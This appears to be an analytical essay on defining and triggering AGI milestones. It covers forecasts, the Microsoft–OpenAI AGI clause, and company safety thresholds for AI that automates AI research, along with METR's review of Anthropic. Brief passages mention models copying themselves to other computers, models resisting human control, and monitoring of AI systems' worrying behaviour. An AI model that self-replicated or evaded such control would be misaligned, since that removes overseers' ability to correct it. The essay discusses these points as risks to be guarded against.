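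Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes later and does not depend on an employer's choice. The 2025 definition requires AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". In November, Lifland and colleagues described such AI as better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and elsewhere as able to automate all white-collar work. These standards differ, because an AI might equal the best lawyers without surpassing them, or do every office job and still be worse than the best novelist.

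In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their forecasts for Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

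Three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, all of them expected the harder milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They took the study to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even their most aggressive model had given that figure less than a 4% chance. Simple extrapolations put Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. Mowshowitz accepts that the evidence supports earlier dates but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

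These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in development. If companies or governments do slow it, anyone scoring the forecasts will have to decide how large a slowdown counts as substantial.

### Choices that nobody observes

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that no company faces the choice that defines Automated Coder. One commenter added that imagining the outcome wouldn't settle a dispute, since a company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would probably fall behind its rivals and fail. The answer would become obvious only once AI was so far past the milestone that firing the engineers did little harm. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

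The objection is correct about resolution, but the milestone is still useful inside a forecasting model, where it marks the point at which AI labour matters more than human labour. However, Lifland explained in the same discussion that he and fellow forecaster Kokotajlo disagree about how reliable an Automated Coder must be and how long its tasks are. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of the required time horizon with Lifland's moved one version of the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029.

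Another reader called the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI useless unless "virtually" was defined. On a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, "virtually all" could mean 950 or 999, and the extra 49 might take longer for AI to master than the first 950. A contract could set the number, but it would also have to specify the tasks, the experts and the tests.

One commenter instead proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. A company that spends as much on coding AI as on software engineers presumably values them about equally, and the figures are in its accounts. The commenter argued that layoffs are a poor measure because labour law affects them so much.

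The accounts leave room for dispute, though. Suppose an AI developer pays its engineers $1 billion a year and spends $300 million on computing for its own coding models, but an outside customer would pay $1.2 billion for the same service. Spending on AI is below payroll at cost but above it at market prices. The ratio is also a poor measure of what the company would lose by giving up either one, because something indispensable can be cheap. If AI replaced every engineer for $50 million a year, spending on it would be only 5% of the old payroll.

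Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 in August 2026, thought that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and assumed that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

until May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. An earlier METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 puts the date in about May 2029, and starting from 4 puts it in about September 2027.

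Companies can measure uplift but not the effects of a hypothetical dismissal, though a trigger should not rely on employees' own estimates of uplift. A company could also test the choice between its engineers and its AI on a small scale, by randomly assigning similar projects to either AI agents alone or engineers without AI. Outside reviewers could then judge the results without knowing which group produced them. The trial would need to last long enough to show whether each group could maintain what it had built. The company would lose some output, but far less than if it gave up its engineers or its AI.

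## Declarations: the Microsoft–OpenAI clause and the claims of September 2026

The parties to a contract can avoid arguments about tasks, wages and growth rates by letting one of them announce when AGI has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract. They revised it repeatedly and in April 2026 replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates.

### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI announced on 22 July 2019 that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company could choose what to license and that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI.

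Microsoft was therefore paying for what OpenAI produced before AGI, but not for AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) says that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved.

The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the definition in OpenAI's Charter with "systems" changed to "a system". The singular arguably rules out a thousand specialized programs that do most work only when combined, but the Charter's other ambiguities remain.

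OpenAI's public announcement described AGI differently, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each at the level of a world expert. Few people master more than two or three fields, so an AI that matched world experts in chemistry, law, music and number theory might meet that description and still be unable to do most paid work.

Journalists have since changed the contract's definition, apparently without noticing. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column from early 2026, paraphrases the condition as outperforming "most humans" at economically valuable work, so "most" now describes the people instead of the work. Fortune (2025) limits the definition to cognitive tasks and requires AI only to match a human. A system that matched the median office worker at most desk jobs would meet Fortune's version but fail the original if physical work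 counts.

Fortune reports that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so until then none of this mattered much. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, because it would regain control of its technology, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious incentive to slow the process down. A clause has almost no resistance to gaming if the party that gains from a declaration can make it alone.

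Yet OpenAI never used the power. Perhaps nobody there thought the definition had been met, but OpenAI also had good reasons not to test it. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in total and supplied OpenAI's computing power, so a disputed declaration would have set OpenAI against the company it most depended on. The clause was probably more useful in negotiations than it could have been as a trigger.

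### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported on a further agreement, signed in 2023 and never published. According to its account of documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability" to earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the maximum profits their terms allowed, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the profit test was added to the Charter's wording, so AI would have had to satisfy both. At the time OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

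The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. A popular but unremarkable product that earned $4 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion in 25 years. An AI that could do every job might never reach that total, because competition can hold down profits as well as revenue.

The test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped their returns, and under this test they could not lose the technology until it could earn enough to pay them everything they were owed. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine joked about the same bargain, imagining that OpenAI would build a superintelligence, send its investors a cheque for their capped return and say "bye". Microsoft mainly cared about whether it would be paid, and a profit figure is a much better measure of that than of intelligence.

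The new test also made a premature declaration harder. But the reported wording refers to an "ability" to generate profits, which OpenAI could have claimed long before it earned any. Checking that claim would have required forecasting a new system's profits over an unstated number of years, at prices nobody had yet charged. If the contract had required audited profits instead, an accountant could have checked whether the test was met, though OpenAI could then have put off meeting it indefinitely by spending its earnings on more computing power.

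### A panel to check the declaration

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring, which gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) said an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. The agreement also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

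Six months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms they announced:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
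| Sale of OpenAI's models through programming interfaces | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself | Limits on computing power until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

The October announcement gives three terms different end points. Exclusivity lasts until AGI, the limits on computing power last until OpenAI declares AGI, and the revenue share lasts until the panel verifies it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the limits would have ended in March and the revenue share in September. Exclusivity could have ended in either month, or earlier if AGI had existed before anyone declared it. The contract may be more precise than the announcement.

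Requiring OpenAI to persuade a panel with no stake in the result was a clear improvement on letting it decide alone, because it still had reason to declare AGI early. Reuters reported that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and that the payments would essentially stop with AGI. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, each year's delay would cost it $10 billion.

Under the announced terms, the panel verified a declaration by OpenAI, and nothing suggests that Microsoft could ask for a ruling if OpenAI did not declare AGI. This weakness mattered less because most of the consequences of AGI favoured OpenAI. But a declaration would also have freed Microsoft from the limits on computing power, and if that had become the most valuable term, OpenAI could have kept the limits in place by not making a declaration.

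The announcement also didn't define AGI or say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how long they would have. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they published neither the definition nor the process.

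It was unclear what would count as a declaration. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, adding that people hadn't really noticed. The companies evidently did not treat this as a formal declaration, since they described the revenue share as ongoing in their February statement.

### Why dates won

On 27 April 2026 the companies announced the terms in the right-hand column of the table. The announcement does not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause was no longer in force, and so did Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Brockman confirmed this in September, when he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

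OpenAI gave certainty, simplicity and greater predictability as its reasons, and these are probably accurate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company whose payments to its largest partner could stop when a panel of unnamed people decided that an unpublished definition had been met.

Both chief executives had also dismissed the concept while their contract depended on it. The Decoder quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella describing a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025, OpenAI had written that it no longer expected AGI to arrive at one sudden moment and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, any date a panel chose would have been partly arbitrary, even though billions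 of dollars depended on it.

Other industries have also replaced disputed conditions with ones that are easier to verify. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bonds covered. Issuers have since moved towards conditions that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. The drawback is that a storm can devastate a city without triggering payment, because the wind was weaker at the named location. Insurers accept some missed payouts to avoid long disputes. OpenAI and Microsoft went further by using a date, which doesn't depend on the event at all.

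It is less clear why the companies waited so long. One explanation is that an AGI clause is most attractive when the parties disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion a year until AGI. OpenAI expects AGI in two years and Microsoft expects it in eight, so OpenAI thinks it will pay $20 billion and Microsoft thinks it will receive $80 billion. A fixed five-year term, with payments totaling $50 billion, would look $30 billion worse to both of them.

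That comparison leaves out the burden of finding out who was right. In 2019 the dispute was remote, and Reuters suggests the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft. By early 2026 Altman was telling CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that stop when it arrives. The companies also had other terms to trade. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, while OpenAI gained a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell on any cloud.

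In the process, they gave up OpenAI's original purpose for the clause, which was to keep AGI out of investors' hands. If AGI arrives in 2027, Microsoft will hold a licence to it for five more years.

OpenAI's contracts may still refer to AGI. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. A contract with Amazon could have its own definition and judge, so the same model could count as AGI under one agreement but not another.

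### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the Microsoft clause ended. Siegler quotes The New Stack's account of a press briefing before the launch, at which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

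Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) adds that Brockman expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model". In a separate interview, quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 7 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release.

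AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Their statements don't clearly satisfy a declaration definition either, such as "OpenAI states that it has achieved AGI." Brockman didn't go that far at the briefing. His remark in the interview was explicit, but he gave it as a personal opinion after avoiding a direct question about the company's position. Huang's statement was the plainest, but he runs a different company, which sells chips to OpenAI. A resolver would probably answer "no" and face many objections.

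Brockman's answer about the contract also shows how much a declaration's value as evidence depends on what it costs to make. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model meets some definition of AGI. If the company would claim AGI 90% of the time when the model meets it and 60% of the time when it doesn't, because the claim is good publicity, a claim raises the observer's estimate only to

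$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%.$$

If a false claim would bring a lawsuit and a humiliating verdict from a panel, the company might make one only 5% of the time, and the same claim would then raise the estimate to 82%. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have had to survive scrutiny by experts and by Microsoft's lawyers. By September 2026, Brockman could make a claim without facing that scrutiny. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

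### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades, and the evidence was uneven.

Evaluators had tested Astra itself on many recent benchmarks. Besides its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two test setups, Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The results cover reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, and AGI Society treats them as evidence about several components of general intelligence.

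For two of the oldest tests, the comparison relies on earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, the original Turing test. Astra can probably converse at least as convincingly as its predecessors, but developers change how a model talks between versions.

The other is the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This was hard to meet when programmers wrote every rule by hand. Developers of large neural networks can rarely trace how billions of learned numbers produced a particular poem or proof, so almost any chatbot passes on a loose reading. On a strict reading, a general account of how the network learned might count as an explanation, and then nothing would ever pass. Results from Astra would not help choose between these readings.

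Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. Several of the tests AGI Society reviews would be awkward to run on it. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree alongside human students. Even if a university agreed, newer models would have replaced Astra long before the result arrived.

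Missing results don't count against Astra, and AGI Society gives no overall verdict. But a panel asked to verify AGI in September 2026 would have had to commission the missing tests or decide which of them did not matter.

A panel would have had more evidence for applying the contract's 2019 definition, because evaluators have since tried Astra on paid work. Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Most of the world's work also involves some physical activity. A panel applying the definition as written would probably have rejected a declaration based on Astra.

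### Lowering the bar and raising it

Gary Marcus responded to Huang, who had offered no list of tasks, by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus had agreed to that list almost two years earlier, so he could not have designed it to exclude Astra, though it may be a flawed sample of human work.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, objected on different grounds. He told Information Age he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but his objection holds only if AGI must match every human ability. A few trivial failures would not disqualify Astra under a definition that requires only most work or most tasks. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test, because the "general" in AGI covers too much.

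Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the wording of OpenAI's Charter leaves out care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a better reason to say the question has no answer yet than to answer "no", since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

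People who say AGI has already arrived complain that critics keep raising the standard. Musser partly supports this complaint, noting that the field redrew the boundary between machine and human intelligence to keep the two separate after programs mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. By some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models, and he and Peter Norvig were already making that case in 2023.

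The complaint is strong against anyone who accepted a test and abandoned it once a machine passed, but much weaker against people who never thought chess required general intelligence, or who learned from the result that it didn't. Companies have also changed their standards. Musser observes that the leading labs now try to collapse the distinction the field used to defend, and OpenAI has gone from describing AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most valuable work to describing it as a "spiritual concept".

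Both accusations are easy to check when someone wrote down a criterion before the system existed. The Charter dates from 2018 and the Marcus–Brundage list from 2024, so neither could have been written with Astra in mind, but "the AGI era" has no earlier version to compare it with.

### When a panel does better

A declaration shows that a particular person or company said something on a particular day. That is enough to resolve a bet on announcements, and it can be enough for a contract if the parties only want to give one of them an option to leave, in which case they should call it an option and price it. When a contractual duty depends on what AI can do, someone other than the interested party has to judge whether AI can do it.

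Drug mergers show that outside judgment can work as a contract trigger. Reuters reports that buyers often promise further payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date, and it describes such triggers as not open to debate. Yet approval is a decision by experts, who weigh messy evidence and sometimes disagree. It works as a trigger because the agency can demand the trial data, follows published procedures, has no stake in the merger and would make the decision with or without it. The panel in the October 2025 agreement was also independent, but the companies announced none of the other three features.

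Independence does little good if the definition is vague. Suppose 60% of qualified experts read "most economically valuable work" strictly and 40% read it loosely, and that on the strict reading a model is not AGI while on the loose one it is. A panel of five, drawn at random from a large pool and deciding by majority, would adopt the loose reading with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.4^3\,0.6^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.4^4\,0.6 + 0.4^5 \approx 32\%.$$

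Nearly one panel in three would reach the opposite result from the others on identical evidence. The parties would know this and fight over the appointments instead of the evidence. A larger panel would follow the majority more reliably, but the majority's reading might not be what the parties meant when they signed.

A panel is therefore most useful when the contract fixes the tasks, the people to compare AI with and the pass mark, and leaves the experts to judge whether the work is good enough. The experts also need access to unreleased models, money to run tests, a deadline with a default answer, and the power to open a case themselves. Without that last power, a company that would be bound by a finding could prevent one by never declaring anything.

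OpenAI and Microsoft could reasonably substitute fixed dates because they were dividing money, and a party that dislikes a date can ask for compensation. But if a model becomes dangerous in 2027, no payment between the parties can make up for a safety duty that only takes effect in 2030.

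## Company safety thresholds

A safety duty has to start when a model becomes dangerous, which may be long before anyone agrees that it is AGI. AI developers' safety policies therefore refer to specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each ability, the policy sets a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

### Why companies name abilities instead of AGI

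Different dangers call for different safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, includes a level for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves. A model reaches this level if it can solve, with a 50% success rate, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must be able to protect it from theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must arrange to check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. Identity checks would do little about a model that resists human control, so a developer with a single trigger called "AGI" would not know which safeguard to install.

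The template always includes at least one level beyond what the developer's current models can do, so that the developer plans safeguards in advance. It also calls for quick tests during training, such as each time a model's effective computing power doubles. METR cautions that the suggested safeguards may not be enough and that the descriptions don't always explain how to measure a level.

Research automation fits this scheme less well. An AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous indirectly, because much more capable models could arrive before people have learned to control the current ones. How fast a company advances also depends on its staff, its computing power and how people use the model, so a threshold for research speed needs a measure of the whole company, similar to a growth statistic, rather than a test of a single model, such as a hacking test.

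### Three thresholds for automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The table compares those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

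| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | A model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | High: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
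| Speed of progress | Twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Who judges | The company, with outside review of its risk reports | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Closer monitoring of AI development, more security and alignment work, public reports | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before wide release or large-scale internal use |

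The same event could have different consequences at the three companies. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all of them, Anthropic would meet its threshold, and Google DeepMind would probably meet its own, since a doubling is surely "substantial". OpenAI would still be far from the fivefold speed that counts as Critical, though it might well have reached High earlier. Deciding whether OpenAI has reached High requires judging whether AI is as helpful as an imagined assistant, while its Critical speed can be measured from dates once people agree on what counts as a model generation.

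The companies have all changed what they measure. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had a broad category for model autonomy, which included models' ability to copy themselves to other computers. The 2025 revision gave self-improvement its own category. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered a model that could significantly speed up research if people used it widely, and gave the example of tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. By September 2025, the threshold required that a model had been used this way and had sped up AI progress as a result. Past progress is easier to check than a model's potential, but waiting for it leaves less time to respond.

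Anthropic has revised its wording most often. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it split its threshold into two levels in March 2025. One was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the other was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

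Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement and described the change as minor.

The two readings differ widely, as a simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows. AI improves because developers use more computing power for training and researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. To double the overall rate of progress, researchers have to find improvements three times as fast. But they also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes four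 to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest improvements have already been found.

The same model shows how little a doubling of productivity would do. It would speed up discoveries by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and progress as a whole by

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2}}{1 + 1} \approx 1.2.$$

By mid-2026 Anthropic had plausibly doubled its researchers' productivity. Its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the code was as good as before and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. If he is right, Anthropic would have met its threshold by the summer on the productivity reading, but not clearly on the pace reading it had adopted in April.

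### How fast Anthropic is advancing

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR carried out between 12 August and 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible.

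The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

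Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. A forecasting platform, which has access only to public models, might therefore have resolved a question about Anthropic's pace differently from an evaluator inside the company.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

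### Whether AI has doubled the pace

The 80% figure can mean two things. If the contributions add up, a doubled pace consists of the old pace plus an equal amount of extra progress, and AI supplies 80% of the extra. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If the contributions multiply, as they would if better tools made each additional researcher more productive too, AI's contribution is

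$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74,$$

and the other factors contribute $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used 1.7 when they updated their predictions.

Neither figure reaches two, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to double the pace by itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the policy's three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in a year "as one would see in two years at baseline". Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

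Eighty percent is a substantial part by either method. If the policy had required AI alone to double the pace, METR's central estimate would have fallen short. Total progress would have had to reach 2.25 times its old pace if contributions were added, or about 2.4 times if they were multiplied.

The baseline is the harder problem. Anthropic has to compare its pace with both the fastest extended progress it observed before AI contributed much and the progress it would expect now without much help from AI. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If the fastest extended stretch before AI contributed much was 20% faster than that average, twice the average is only 1.7 times the pace of that stretch.

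The comparison with expected progress is similarly ambiguous. If the non-AI factors behind the other 20% of the acceleration would have been present anyway, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.15 to 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so its actual pace is again about 1.7 times the expected pace. If "expected" progress means that the old trend continues, the actual pace is twice the expected pace. Two people who accept all of METR's numbers could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

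Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold. That is a natural reading of the policy, but METR's interval also includes a pace well below two.

### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic's own public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
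|---|---|
| August | AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

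The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model, while the determination of 10 November rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic made that determination in an amendment to its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it.

The August statement was more misleading. METR could read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and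 2 to matter in practice, but the public wording made Anthropic appear safely below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet". If the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, Anthropic took almost four months to recognize it, which at twice the normal pace amounts to nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

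A benchmark trend only shows acceleration after Anthropic has trained and tested the faster-improving models. This delay is a good argument for letting the company act on what it expects, but an expectation is much harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how fast it expected them to arrive or how much AI would contribute.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, which makes checking even harder. The material METR saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts of future models' scores. The last two matter most for the policy's condition that acceleration will probably increase. METR reported no clear bottleneck, but readers can't examine its reasons.

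Anthropic is reasonably worried that publishing ways to speed up AI research would help other developers, which would conflict with the purpose of a safety policy. But a regulator or independent auditor could review the evidence in confidence and be required to publish a verdict. METR had this kind of access but could not compel Anthropic to grant it. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

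Anthropic's determination is still better evidence than executives' September remarks about AGI. A company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, but it can also be sued for leaving out a risk, which gives it a reason to warn investors early.

Meeting the threshold has modest practical consequences. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats or worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After announcing that it had met the threshold, the company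 was still "evaluating the implications".

The most relevant policy was also not ready when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a framework for how quickly AI development should proceed, with a target date about two months after that declaration.

### How companies handle doubt

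METR's main measurement has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. A company's response would then depend on where its policy places the burden of proof. A company that acts only on proof of a doubling would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would add safeguards.

Developers have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a safety threshold without confirming that it had. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the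 agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precautionary activation works well when the safeguards are affordable and already exist. At even odds, the cost rule for triggers favours acting whenever missing the event would be worse than a false alarm. Precautionary activation also reduces the pressure on testers, because the company can release a product without first settling a close scientific question. However, it means that forecasters who predict when a company will activate its safeguards are predicting when its doubts will become large enough. Better tests could delay that date even if the models were the same.

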